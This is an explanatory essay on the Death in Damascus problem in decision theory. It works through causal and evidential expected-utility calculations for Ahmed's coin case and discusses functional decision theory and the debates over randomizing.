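# Paying for an unpredictable coin in Death in Damascus

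## Death in Damascus and two ways to calculate expected utility

Death in Damascus is a problem in decision theory, the study of what a person ought to do given her beliefs and desires. A man has to choose which of two cities to be in tomorrow. Death has already predicted his choice, is rarely wrong, and will be waiting in the city he predicted. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the problem in 1978, in the paper that introduced causal decision theory (CDT), and philosophers have argued ever since about what it means for that theory. According to CDT, you should choose the act with the highest expected utility, holding fixed your degrees of belief about whatever your act cannot cause. According to its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on your performing it. In 2014 Arif Ahmed added a merchant who sells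 a coin whose fall Death cannot predict, and CDT appears to imply that the man must not pay even the smallest fee for it. To see why, we first need to know how the two theories handle the choice without the coin.

### The story and the appointment book

Gibbard and Harper took their plot from an old tale, which Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces through Somerset Maugham's *Sheppey* (1933) to versions from the ninth century or earlier. A man runs into Death in Damascus. Death looks startled, then tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, and the next day Death knocks at his door there. The man protests that he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew that their appointment was in Aleppo.

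Gibbard and Harper turn the tale into a decision problem by telling the man how Death works. Death uses an appointment book that lists a time and a place, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in at that time. Death fills in the book weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions. The man knows that the book already has an entry for him for tomorrow, but not which city it lists. He would take his being in Damascus tomorrow as strong evidence that the book lists Damascus, and his being in Aleppo as strong evidence that it lists Aleppo, but nothing he does now can change the entry.

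### The two formulas

Both theories work with the same ingredients. A *credence* is a degree of belief, on the scale of a probability from 0 to 1. A *utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. An *act* is something the agent can directly do, and a *state* is a way the world might be which, together with the act, settles the outcome. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, writes the recipe for expected utility in a form that leaves one thing open on purpose:

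$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s \text{ if } a)\,u(a,s)$$

An act's expected utility is calculated by multiplying the utility of doing the act in each state by the probability of that state if you do the act, then adding up the results. The theories differ on what "if" means here.

EDT reads it as ordinary conditional probability. The credence in a state conditional on an act, P(s | a), is the credence that both hold divided by the credence that the act takes place:

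$$V(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,u(a,s)$$

CDT, in the version that David Lewis gave it, uses the agent's plain credence in each state, and gives it the same weight whichever act is under consideration:

$$U(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

The letters V and U come from Gibbard and Harper. V measures how much you would welcome the news that you were going to do the act, while U measures how well the act serves your ends.

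The CDT formula can give the wrong answer when the states are chosen badly. In the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. Suppose passing is worth 10, failing is worth 0, the effort of studying subtracts 1, and his credence that he will pass is 0.6. With "pass" and "fail" as the states, studying has an expected utility of 5 and not studying has 6. Not studying would come out ahead by 1 whatever his credence. The calculation is mistaken because it treats passing as settled, when studying makes passing more likely.

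EDT fixes this by using the credence in passing conditional on studying, which is higher. That works for the exam, but conditional credences also reflect correlations that don't come from an act's effects. In Lu's example, seeing that someone has brought an umbrella should raise your credence in rain, even though the umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

CDT solves this problem by restricting which states can be used. The student should divide the possibilities by how his result depends on what he does: he would pass only if he studied, he would pass either way, or he would fail either way. Studying tonight cannot change which of these is true. If his credences in them are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, studying has an expected utility of 7 and idling has 3. Lewis called such states *dependency hypotheses*. Each specifies, in as much detail as matters to the agent, whether and how the things he cares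 about depend on his present acts. Brian Skyrms proposed a similar division, based on the factors outside the agent's influence, which the literature calls a *K-partition*. Gibbard and Harper used credences in conditionals such as "if I were to go to Aleppo, Death would be there". The three versions agree about the man in Damascus because the entry is already in the book, so his credence in that conditional is just his credence that the entry is Aleppo.

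### Ten for survival, nothing for death

The states in the man's decision problem are what is written in the book, or equivalently where Death will be. Let survival have a utility of 10 and death a utility of 0.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Write *q* for the man's current credence that Death is in Damascus. CDT gives

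- U(Aleppo) = 10*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 10*q*
- U(Damascus) = 0*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10(1 − *q*)

so Aleppo is better when *q* is above one half, Damascus is better when it is below, and at exactly one half they tie at 5 each.

CDT rules out using "Death finds me" and "Death misses me" as the states, because whether Death misses the man depends on what he does. If Damascus is written in the book, riding to Aleppo saves him. With these states, both rows of the table would contain 0 and 10, and the two cities would tie whatever the man believed. Lewis noticed that, in general, every act gets the same score if each state already fixes how good the outcome is.

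For EDT the figure that matters is *r*, the predictor's reliability: the probability that Death is in whichever city the man chooses. Conditional on going to Aleppo, he has a credence of *r* that Death is in Aleppo and 1 − *r* that Death is in Damascus. Conditional on staying, it is the other way round. So

- V(Aleppo) = V(Damascus) = 10(1 − *r*)

When *r* is 0.99, each city has an expected utility of 0.1 under EDT. The man's prospects are very poor, and he should be indifferent between the two cities. The current value of *q* does not affect this result.

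### Why the man cannot settle

CDT's verdict depends on *q*, and *q* depends on what the man thinks he is going to do. Let *x* be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. Death can be in Damascus in two ways: the man stays and Death is right, or the man leaves and Death is wrong. Adding the two gives

$$q = r(1-x) + (1-r)x$$

Take *r* = 0.99 and suppose the man initially thinks he will probably stay, with *x* at 0.3. Then *q* is 0.696, and Aleppo beats Damascus by 6.96 to 3.04. He notices this and begins to lean towards Aleppo. But Death is good at predicting him, so the more he expects to be in Aleppo, the more he expects Death to be there too. If *x* climbs to 0.8, *q* drops to 0.206 and Damascus is far ahead, so he leans back towards staying. The sizes of the swings below are arbitrary, but the expected utilities determine their direction.

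| Credence that he will go to Aleppo (*x*) | Credence that Death is in Damascus (*q*) | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.696 | 6.96 | 3.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.206 | 2.06 | 7.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.892 | 8.92 | 1.08 |
| 1 (he has decided on Aleppo) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0 (he has decided on Damascus) | 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The problem is worst in the last two rows. Making up his mind does not help, because once he is sure of going to one city, CDT rates the other at 9.9. Philosophers call this *decision instability*. The pressure to switch stops only at *x* = 0.5, where *q* is also one half and neither city looks better than the other. Whether a deliberating man would settle there depends on how he revises his beliefs as he goes.

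All this assumes that the man can have credences about his own choice while he is still making it. Isaac Levi denied this. He held that deliberating about a choice rules out predicting it, and that any theory that allows a deliberating agent such credences is mistaken. James Joyce replied that they are legitimate, and that CDT does not need them to calculate an expected utility anyway. The second point seems right, since 10*q* and 10(1 − *q*) contain no credence in an act. Even so, a man who refused to predict his own choice would still have a *q*, and once he had decided, he would still have strong evidence that he had picked the wrong city.

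Philosophers disagree about how much this instability counts against CDT. Reed Richter used unstable cases in the 1980s to argue against the theory, while Gibbard and Harper held that instability was the correct answer. Armendt does not see a difficulty for CDT either. He argues that a rational choice should rest on all the relevant beliefs you have when you make it, so the recommendation ought to change when your beliefs do. On this view, "go to Aleppo" at *q* = 0.696 and "stay" at *q* = 0.206 are consistent because they rest on different beliefs, but this does not yet settle which city the man should be in tomorrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such cases do not refute CDT but show that it needs to be extended to cover them.

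The instability doesn't depend on the symmetry of the two cities either. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, uses a version in which the journey costs 1, so going to Aleppo yields 9 if Death is in Damascus and −1 if he is in Aleppo. EDT is no longer indifferent. With *r* at 0.99, it gives 0.1 for staying and −0.9 for going, so it recommends staying. CDT now gives 10(1 − *q*) for staying and 10*q* − 1 for going. The tie moves from *q* = 0.5 to *q* = 0.55, but the instability remains, since a man certain that he will stay rates going at 8.9 and staying at 0.1.

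Skyrms (2022), in an appendix to Harper's *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, gives a definition that fits both versions. A problem with two acts and two states is of the Death in Damascus type if being very confident that you will do either act makes the other one better, and exactly one degree of confidence in between makes them equally good.

Newcomb's problem, the most famous dispute between the two theories, also has a reliable predictor but lacks this instability. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take a second box containing $1,000. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that it contains the million. CDT recommends taking both, because together they hold $1,000 more than the closed box whatever she predicted. Growing sure that you will take both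 gives you no reason to change your mind. As Lu observes, a causal decision theorist can settle Newcomb's problem without forming any particular credence about the prediction, whereas in Damascus what CDT recommends depends on that credence.

At the tie, where *q* = 0.5, CDT rates each city at 5, which is what an even chance of survival would be worth. But the man's credence that he will survive is 0.01 throughout his deliberation, because he thinks it 99 per cent likely that Death will be in whichever city he ends up in.

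Both numbers follow from his beliefs. When CDT evaluates going to Aleppo, it gives the possibility that the book lists Damascus a weight of one half, which is his credence in it. If the book lists Damascus, he will almost certainly be in Damascus, so his credence that the book lists Damascus *and* he goes to Aleppo is only 0.005. CDT still uses one half because it calculates how he would fare if he went to Aleppo, and going there would not change the book. EDT counts only the cases in which he goes to Aleppo, and in 99 out of 100 of those, Death is there.

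## The offer of the coin and the proof that causal decision theory refuses it

Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (*Analysis*, 2014) keeps Gibbard and Harper's two cities and the appointment book with its earlier entry. A merchant offers the man a fair coin for a small fee. If it lands heads he goes to Aleppo, and if it lands tails he stays in Damascus. Using the coin would raise his chance of survival from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. In Lu's retelling, the man asks whether Death has already predicted if he will accept. The merchant says Death has, but the coin is indeterministic, so nothing Death could know in advance settles how it will land. Death can therefore foresee the purchase but can predict the city no better than chance.

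With *r* at 0.99, about 990 of every thousand people who choose a city themselves will die, compared with about 500 of every thousand who buy the coin. The fee in the worked examples, *d* = 0.1, is one hundredth of what the man's life is worth to him, and Ahmed thinks the man should obviously pay it. The proof assumes that Death can foresee every way the man might make up his mind but cannot foresee the toss, though philosophers dispute whether this is possible.

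### Three acts and four states

The man can now choose among three acts, and the outcome depends on both which city Death is in and how the coin lands. In Ahmed's table below, *d* is the fee.

| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the coin | −*d* | 10 − *d* | 10 − *d* | −*d* |

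A man who buys the coin pays for it whether or not he survives, so the bottom row contains −*d* where the other rows contain 0.

Lu defends including heads and tails in the states against the objection that there is no toss unless the man buys. He replies that the merchant can toss the coin anyway, and he shows that splitting a state in two never changes an act's expected utility under CDT if the agent doesn't care about the difference between the halves. In Newcomb's problem, for example, we could divide each state according to whether the closed box is red, and CDT would still recommend taking both boxes. Someone who thinks there is no fact about how an untossed indeterministic coin would have landed can leave the coin out of the states. The table then has two columns, one for each city where Death might be, and the coin's entry in both is its average payoff, 5 − *d*.

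### The proof

Suppose that Death is in Damascus. Going to Aleppo is worth 10 and staying is worth 0. The coin gives the man an even chance of each, so it is worth 5 − *d*. If Death is in Aleppo, the 10 and the 0 change places and the coin is again worth 5 − *d*. Wherever Death is, then, the coin is worth the average of the two direct choices, minus the fee. The same holds for expected utilities:

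$$U(\text{coin})=\tfrac12 U(\text{Aleppo})+\tfrac12 U(\text{Damascus})-d$$

The direct choices have expected utilities of 10*q* and 10(1 − *q*), which add up to 10 whatever *q* is. So

$$U(\text{coin})=5-d$$

Two numbers that add up to 10 cannot both be less than 5, so at least one of the direct choices is worth 5 or more and beats the coin by at least *d*. This is true for every *q*, though the man may not know which city beats the coin until he has worked out his own *q*.

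| Credence that Death is in Damascus (*q*) | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | U(coin), with *d* = 0.1 | Shortfall of the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The shortfall is *d* plus ten times the distance between *q* and one half, and the fee *d* is often the smaller part. At *q* = 0.7 a free coin would still be 2 short of going to Aleppo, so the merchant would have to pay the man more than 2 to take it. A free coin ties with the direct choices only at *q* = 0.5, and any fee then makes it worse than they are.

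Ahmed's own proof, which Lu reproduces, is by contradiction. Suppose that the coin beats staying in Damascus, so that 5 − *d* is greater than 10(1 − *q*). Then 10*q* must be greater than 5 + *d*, which means that going to Aleppo beats the coin. The coin can therefore beat either city, but not both. Lu adds an equation, missing from Ahmed's paper, that sets the overall credence in heads at one half. This follows from the coin's being fair whichever city Death is in, so it isn't an extra assumption.

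The proof depends on that last condition, that the man regards the coin's fall as independent of Death's location. Suppose instead that he thought the merchant's coin was 80 per cent likely to send him to whichever city Death was not in. With the same fee, that coin would be worth 7.9, and CDT would recommend buying it whenever *q* was between 0.21 and 0.79, because it would carry information about Death's appointment book. CDT can recommend paying for such information, but it puts no value on being unpredictable once the prediction has been made.

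### Biased coins and other payoffs

The coin does not have to be fair. If it has a chance *h* of sending the man to Aleppo, then

$$U(\text{coin})=h\,U(\text{Aleppo})+(1-h)\,U(\text{Damascus})-d$$

A weighted average of two numbers is never greater than the larger of them, so the coin is again worth less than going to the better city, by at least the fee. At *q* = 0.7, a coin with an 80 per cent chance of Aleppo is worth 6.2 before the fee and 6.1 after it, while going to Aleppo is worth 7. Biasing the coin further towards the better city raises its value, but even a coin that always picks that city is worth no more than going there directly, and the fee still has to be paid.

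The proof also works with other payoffs. In Khan's version, where the journey reduces utility by 1, the expected utilities of the direct choices add up to 9, so one of the cities is always worth at least 4.5, while the fair coin is worth 4.5 − *d*. If survival were worth more in one city than in the other, the coin's value would vary with *q*, but it would still be an average of the values of the two direct choices, minus the fee. The same reasoning applies to ten cities and a ten-sided die.

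The proof requires that the man care only about whether he lives, where he ends up and what he has paid. If he also cared about having had a real chance of survival, buying the coin would give him something that neither city does, and its value would no longer be an average of theirs. Some defenders of CDT have tried to justify paying the fee this way.

The proof does not use Death's reliability, *r*. Reliability affects what the man's *q* is likely to be, but the proof holds for every *q*. If his *q* is 0.5, he has the same reason to refuse the coin whether he faces a Death who is right 99 times in 100 or a stranger who guessed a city at random, and he loses 0.1 by buying it in either case.

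### What evidential decision theory would pay

The coin's value under EDT is also 5 − *d*. Conditional on buying it, the man has an even chance of missing Death, wherever Death goes when he predicts a purchase. Even if Death waited in Damascus for everyone he predicted would use a coin, the coin would still send half of them to Aleppo.

But EDT gives each direct choice only 10(1 − *r*). It therefore recommends the coin whenever

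$$5-d>10(1-r)$$

which rearranges to

$$d<10\left(r-\tfrac12\right)$$

The right-hand side is the break-even fee, the price at which EDT is indifferent between buying the coin and choosing a city directly.

| Reliability (*r*) | V of either city | Break-even fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

If the predictor is perfect, EDT implies that the man should give up as much as half the value of his life to use the coin. Some people find that excessive. The blog post *Dicing with death*, which discusses Ahmed's paper of the same title, considers a case in which using the coin means losing both arms. EDT could still recommend using it, and the post suggests that this is much less obviously right than paying a small sum.

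The bottom half of the table shows that the theories disagree even when the predictor is only modestly reliable. A close friend might be right 60 per cent of the time. EDT would still recommend paying up to 1 to avoid being predicted by this friend, while CDT would recommend paying nothing. With the fee at 0.1, the theories disagree as soon as *r* is above 0.51. To defend CDT by objecting to Ahmed's set-up, one therefore has to explain why even a modestly reliable predictor could not foresee the man's own choice better than the coin's fall. It isn't enough to point out that nobody could predict people as well as Death does.

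If Death predicts one choice more reliably than the other, the lower reliability determines the most that an agent who follows EDT would pay for the coin. Suppose he catches 99 per cent of those who leave and 80 per cent of those who stay. Staying then has an expected value of 2 under EDT, so the agent would pay at most 3 for the coin.

### Random Coin and functional decision theory

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) uses a version of Ahmed's case, called Random Coin, to argue for a third theory. Life is worth $1,000, travel to Aleppo is free, and a man named Rhinehart sells an indeterministic coin for $1. Death predicts perfectly where you will be if you don't buy the coin, and he can predict whether you will buy it, but he can only guess how it will land.

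The CDT calculation is the same as Ahmed's, but with larger amounts. Whichever city Death is in, the coin has an expected utility of 499, which is half of $1,000 minus the $1 fee. Going directly to one of the cities always has an expected utility of at least 500. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even a committed defender of CDT would refuse to pay the dollar.

They start from a version without the coin, in which fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. CDT sometimes leads people to pay the dollar even though they are certain to die when they arrive. Comparing the two purchases makes CDT look even stranger. In the running example, a man with *q* at 0.7 rates Aleppo at 7 and Damascus at 3, so he would pay up to 4 to hire the camel, which leaves his chance of survival at 1 per cent. He would pay nothing for the coin, even though it raises that chance to 50 per cent.

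Soares and Levinstein conclude that CDT overlooks a way in which the world depends on what you choose. On their view, if you had gone to Aleppo without a coin, Death would have been there, because he knows how you make decisions. CDT denies this, since going to Aleppo doesn't change what Death has already written. Functional decision theory (FDT) accepts it. According to FDT, you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure is run, including inside a predictor. An act's expected utility is

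$$U_{FDT}(a)=\sum_s P\big(s\mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G)=a)\big)\,u(a,s)$$

Here *P* is the agent's credences and *G* is a diagram of what she thinks depends on what. The "do" means she supposes that her procedure outputs *a* and works out what else would be different. CDT can be written in nearly the same way, but with "do" applied to the act itself, which leaves Death's entry as it was. Setting the procedure's output changes both the act and the entry, because both depend on the procedure.

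For Random Coin the calculation has three steps:

1. Suppose the procedure's output is "stay in Damascus". Death's prediction depends on the same procedure, so he is in Damascus too. You die, and the payoff is 0.
2. Suppose the output is "go to Aleppo". Death is now in Aleppo, and the payoff is 0 again.
3. Suppose the output is "buy the coin". Death foresees the purchase and waits in Damascus with some probability *p*. The coin sends you to Aleppo half the time, so you survive that way with probability *p*/2. Death waits in Aleppo with probability 1 − *p*, and the coin keeps you in Damascus half the time, which adds (1 − *p*)/2. The total is one half whatever *p* is. Half of $1,000 minus $1 is $499.

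FDT therefore recommends the coin, which has an expected utility of 499, compared with 0 for choosing without it. If Death is only 99 per cent reliable and we return to the scale of 10, with a fee of 0.1, the expected utilities are 4.9 with the coin and 0.1 without it.

All three theories assign the coin the same value, but they differ on the value of going without it. CDT gives the better city at least 5 because it holds the entry fixed while comparing the cities. EDT and FDT give each city 10(1 − *r*), EDT because the man's choice is evidence about the entry and FDT because the entry depends on how he chooses.

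FDT's verdict therefore depends on how Death makes his predictions. In the 2017 paper, Death runs a copy, or a near copy, of your decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares published a later version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, and the journal manuscript no longer requires a copy. Death might just look you up in an appointment book. As long as you believe the book reliably predicts where you will be, the manuscript treats its entry as depending on your decision procedure.

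FDT does not, however, act on every correlation between a prediction and a choice. The manuscript describes a predictor in Newcomb's problem who goes only by eye colour, because 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knew this would take both boxes, since her reasoning does not influence her eye colour. Similarly, if Death wrote "Damascus" beside the name of everyone born there, a man following FDT who knew this would ride to Aleppo without buying the coin.

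Soares and Levinstein do not think the coin vindicates EDT, although EDT also recommends buying it. They argue that EDT cannot tell this correlation from ones it should ignore, and illustrate this with a blackmail letter. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. She sends you a letter only if either there are no termites and you will pay her $1,000, or there are termites and you will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying would be excellent evidence that the house is sound, so EDT recommends it. But the termites are there or not however you respond to letters, so both CDT and FDT recommend keeping the $1,000.

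FDT also has an unsolved problem. A mathematical function cannot give two different outputs for the same input, so if your procedure leads to buying the coin, supposing that it led to staying in Damascus on the same input means supposing something logically impossible. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions, or of how similar Death's procedure must be to yours for the two to vary together. They think it is clear enough what follows in Random Coin. That seems fair if Death is running a copy of your procedure, but it is less clear what follows if Death uses an appointment book whose workings nobody has described.

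### The room left for another version of CDT

In a footnote, Soares and Levinstein say they regard Random Coin as a counterexample to the versions of CDT proposed by James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, in which an agent revises her credences about her own acts until the acts' expected utilities give her no reason to revise further. They don't rule out that some other version would recommend the coin.

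To close this gap, they offer another case, Death on Olympus. You can go to either city, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die there, you get to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you. After the fee, dying on Olympus is therefore worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1. Death again predicts where you will be.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
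| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, either city is better than Olympus. But FDT recommends climbing Olympus, because Death will be waiting wherever you choose to go and only Olympus offers any consolation. No standard form of CDT can recommend the climb. The one possible exception that Soares and Levinstein know of is a theory by Wolfgang Spohn, which also recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem.

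If Death is in Aleppo, buying the coin is better than going to Aleppo, and if Death is in Damascus, buying it is better than staying in Damascus. So neither city is better than the coin in both cases. A causal decision theorist can therefore recommend the coin without recommending an act that is worse than some particular alternative in both cases. But she still has to explain why the man should not take the act with the highest U.

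### From the proof to the charge that CDT is false

The proof establishes what CDT recommends, but to refute CDT we also need a claim about what the man ought to do. Lu sets out Ahmed's argument in three premises:

1. CDT does not recommend buying the coin.
2. Buying the coin is the uniquely rational thing to do.
3. A decision theory that fails to recommend the uniquely rational act in this case cannot be the correct one.

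It follows that CDT is not the correct theory.

The proof shows that CDT always ranks some other act strictly above buying the coin, so if the man should take the act with the highest U, paying for the coin is a mistake. For Ahmed's purposes, paying only needs to be permissible. A defender of CDT who accepts the proof has to say that it is irrational for the man to give up a hundredth of the value of his life for an even chance of keeping it, and can't say that either choice is reasonable.

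Several replies deny that CDT, properly understood, refuses the coin. The post *Dicing with death* objects that Ahmed's reasoning neglects how a rational person's credences change while she deliberates. It adds that Ahmed mentions this reply in his fifth footnote but misleadingly presents it as an alternative to CDT. Whether or not the reply counts as CDT, revising the man's credences is not enough to get him to buy the coin. The proof covers every value of *q*, including the one he has when he finishes deliberating, so if he then chooses the act with the highest U, he won't choose the coin.

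To reject the first premise, then, a causal decision theorist has to change something else. She could change the rule for choosing, for instance by requiring that an act be ratifiable, meaning that it still has the highest causal expected utility supposing the agent has decided on it. She could change how the outcomes count, by giving weight to chances themselves or to avoiding risk. *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* uses risk aversion to address related unstable problems. Or she could divide the decision in two, so that the man decides about the coin first and chooses a city later, if he still has to.

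A dispute about a similar argument in Ahmed's book shows how difficult the first of these changes is. Weirich (2015), reviewing *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes a case with two buttons, both of which kill all psychopaths. You would like a world without psychopaths and are confident that you are not one. Pressing button A is free, but it is evidence that you are a psychopath and about to die. Pressing button B has a small cost but isn't evidence of anything. CDT ranks B above doing nothing, and A above B, since the two buttons have the same effects and A is free. Ahmed argues that CDT must therefore rank A above doing nothing, which looks suicidal. As with the coin, CDT advises against paying a small cost to avoid an act that would be very bad news.

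Weirich replies that preferences need not carry over when the set of options changes. He also suggests that CDT can keep its way of evaluating acts but choose between them partly by their expected utility given that you perform them. In Damascus this would favour the coin, which has an expected utility of 4.9 given that the man buys it, while each city has only 0.1 given that he chooses it. But these are the numbers that EDT assigns, and in Newcomb's problem the same rule would recommend taking only the closed box, which hardly any causal decision theorist accepts. So causal decision theorists need a principled account of when an act's expected utility given that it is performed should count, and Weirich's suggestion does not by itself provide one.

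Lu accepts that CDT does not recommend the coin and disputes the other two premises. The third is hard to reject on its own, since a theory of rational choice fails at its one task if it misses the uniquely rational choice. The way to resist it is to deny that the man faces a genuine decision problem. If nobody could coherently believe that Death has the powers in the story, then giving poor advice to someone who does believe it is not a flaw in CDT. Lu's doubts about those powers serve partly to support this reply.

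Lu also disputes the claim that the man ought to buy the coin. William Harper held that a deliberating agent can turn himself into a chance device. If so, Lu argues, the man would be paying for something he can do for free. He could even toss the penny he was about to hand to the merchant. Ahmed's set-up rules out both options by making everything except the merchant's coin predictable to Death. Lu maintains that the man should still refuse, because Death's entry is already in the book and paying the fee would not change it.

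## What Death can and cannot predict

The merchant's coin is worth paying for only if the man has no free way of being equally unpredictable. Whether he has one depends on what Death can predict and on what "randomizing" means. Philosophers have used the word for at least four different things, and Death may be able to predict some of them but not others.

### Coins, mixed acts, indecision and picking

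Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, asks what happens after the man has bought and tossed the merchant's coin. If the coin lands heads, the man sees it and sets off for Aleppo. If Death could read his mind at that moment, the toss would have gained him nothing, and he would want to toss another coin. Ahmed avoids this problem because Death wrote his entry weeks earlier and can't revise it.

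Without the merchant, the man could still randomize his choice, at odds he sets himself and without paying. He could flip his own penny to decide where to go, or he might leave the decision to some process in his own head. Either would be a *mixed act*, one that gives each direct choice a set chance.

Zollman distinguishes being undecided from mixing. His example is Julie, who will order lunch tomorrow but hasn't thought about it yet. She doesn't know what she will order, but she hasn't chosen to leave it to chance. Zollman counts someone as mixing only if she chooses to be less certain about what she will do than she could have been. By this test, a man who is still deciding between the two cities isn't mixing, but Zollman would say he is if he finishes deliberating and is still uncertain.

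When the two cities are tied in expected utility, the man ends his indecision by *picking* one, and something other than expected utility tips him towards it. James Joyce's version of CDT allows him to pick either city. Picking need not be random. Someone who always takes whichever option he heard first has no reason for doing so, but a person who knows him well could predict his choice.

| | Is it one of his options? | Cost | What Death foresees in Ahmed's case |
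|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing the merchant's coin | Yes | *d* | The purchase, but not how the coin lands |
| A mixed act by his own means | Yes, if he has a penny or can set odds in his head | Nothing | The act and its result |
| Being undecided | No, it is a state he is in before he acts | Nothing | That he will be undecided, and how it will end |
| Picking | Not a separate one, since he picks by going to a city | Nothing | Which city he picks |

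Ahmed's argument depends on all four entries in the last column. If Death could not predict the result of the man's own penny, or of his picking, the man would have no reason to pay for the merchant's coin.

### Harper's chance device

William Harper's *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (1986) gives Death much weaker powers than Ahmed does. It treats the problem as a zero-sum game, in which Death gains whatever the man loses. Harper imagines the man wavering between the cities. Under Brian Skyrms's models of deliberation, the man's credence settles at one half. If it moves in either direction, his own reasoning brings it back.

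Harper then makes the bolder claim that the man doesn't need a coin. If the man's reasoning really shapes his intentions, he "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". If he is then forced to choose immediately, or allowed to act on a whim, there is an objective chance of one half that he stays.

Harper explicitly assumes that Death can predict which mixture the man chooses but not its result, whether the device is inside the man or outside him. On the running scale, an even mixture is then worth 5 wherever Death waits. Any other mixture is worth less, because Death can wait in the city the man is more likely to choose. If the man has a 60 per cent chance of staying in Damascus, Death will predict this and wait there, so the mixture is worth only 4.

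The online post *Statistical Death in Damascus* describes a similar predictor, who knows the distribution of your acts but not which act you will perform. (The post's calculations were later withdrawn, but the distinction doesn't depend on them.) This Death takes less advantage of an uneven mixture than Harper's does, because he goes to each city with the same probability as you do. If your chance of staying in Damascus is 60 per cent, so is his chance of waiting there, and you survive 48 per cent of the time, for an expected utility of 4.8. An even mixture is still the best you can do against him, with an expected utility of 5.

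Harper's argument has a gap between the man's credence and the objective chance. At the tie, the man's credence that he will stay is one half. It doesn't follow that the objective chance is one half, because a habit he doesn't know about may already have determined whether he stays.

Even without hidden habits, the credence at which he gets stuck may be the wrong one to use as a chance. Harper considers a man whose mother lives in Damascus, so that being there is worth a little more whether he lives or dies. On the running scale this adds 0.5 to staying. Harper says that deliberation gets stuck at one half again, but the expected utilities don't bear this out:

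- U(Damascus) = 10(1 − *q*) + 0.5
- U(Aleppo) = 10*q*

These tie at *q* = 0.525. If Death predicts direct choices perfectly, the man's credence that he will stay is also 0.525. Harper recommends an even mixture, and he is right that this is the best the man can guarantee himself, since it is worth 5.25 wherever Death is. But a man who turned his credences into chances would stay 52.5 per cent of the time. If Death foresaw this and waited in Damascus, the man could expect only about 5.01. The difference is small, but it means that getting stuck is not the same as performing Harper's mixed act. The man would have to choose the even odds deliberately.

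Suppose the man can toss a coin of his own for free, and Death can predict that toss no better than the merchant's. Under CDT, the free mixed act is worth 5 and the merchant's coin is worth 4.9, whatever the man's *q*. EDT gives the same values, because Death is no better at foreseeing the free toss than the bought one. Both theories therefore recommend against buying the coin, because the man would be paying 0.1 for something he already has. Ahmed's case is then no objection to CDT.

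Harper still needs more than the rule of choosing the act with the highest U. At *q* = 0.7, going straight to Aleppo is worth 7, more than any mixture. He recommends the mixed act because he also requires a rational choice to be ratifiable, and going straight to either city is not.

### When Death punishes mixing

In a variant of the problem from Paul Weirich's *Decision instability* (1985), as Armendt recounts it, Death would know if the man used a mixed act. He would then leave his appointments and find the man wherever he was.

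In Weirich's variant, Death comes after the man *because* he mixed. The punishment is an effect of the act, so CDT takes it into account and gives mixing an expected utility of 0. In Ahmed's case, Death wrote down a city weeks ago and does not react to anything the man does. If Death foresaw how the man's penny would land, the penny will send the man to that city. But the toss has no effect on the entry, so CDT does not count this against tossing the penny, which it still values at 5.

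If Weirich's Death also went after the merchant's customers, the coin would be worth −*d* and neither theory would recommend it. Ahmed's case requires Death to defeat every free method of randomizing but not the paid one.

Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, suggests that an agent might be unable to randomize because the penalty for it is heavy or because the world is deterministic. Ahmed can't simply assume determinism, because then the merchant's coin would be deterministic too. He needs a world in which the coin's outcome is a matter of chance but the man's choice is not, or is less so.

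Weirich also objects that Harper's rule recommends nothing when mixing is unavailable. Harper accepts this. He calls cases without any ratifiable act pathological and doesn't mind that CDT recommends nothing in them. Weirich thinks people in such cases can still choose well or badly. In his version of the problem, one city is a better place to be caught than the other, and he thinks the man should go there. There seems to be no good reason for a theory of rational choice to leave such cases out.

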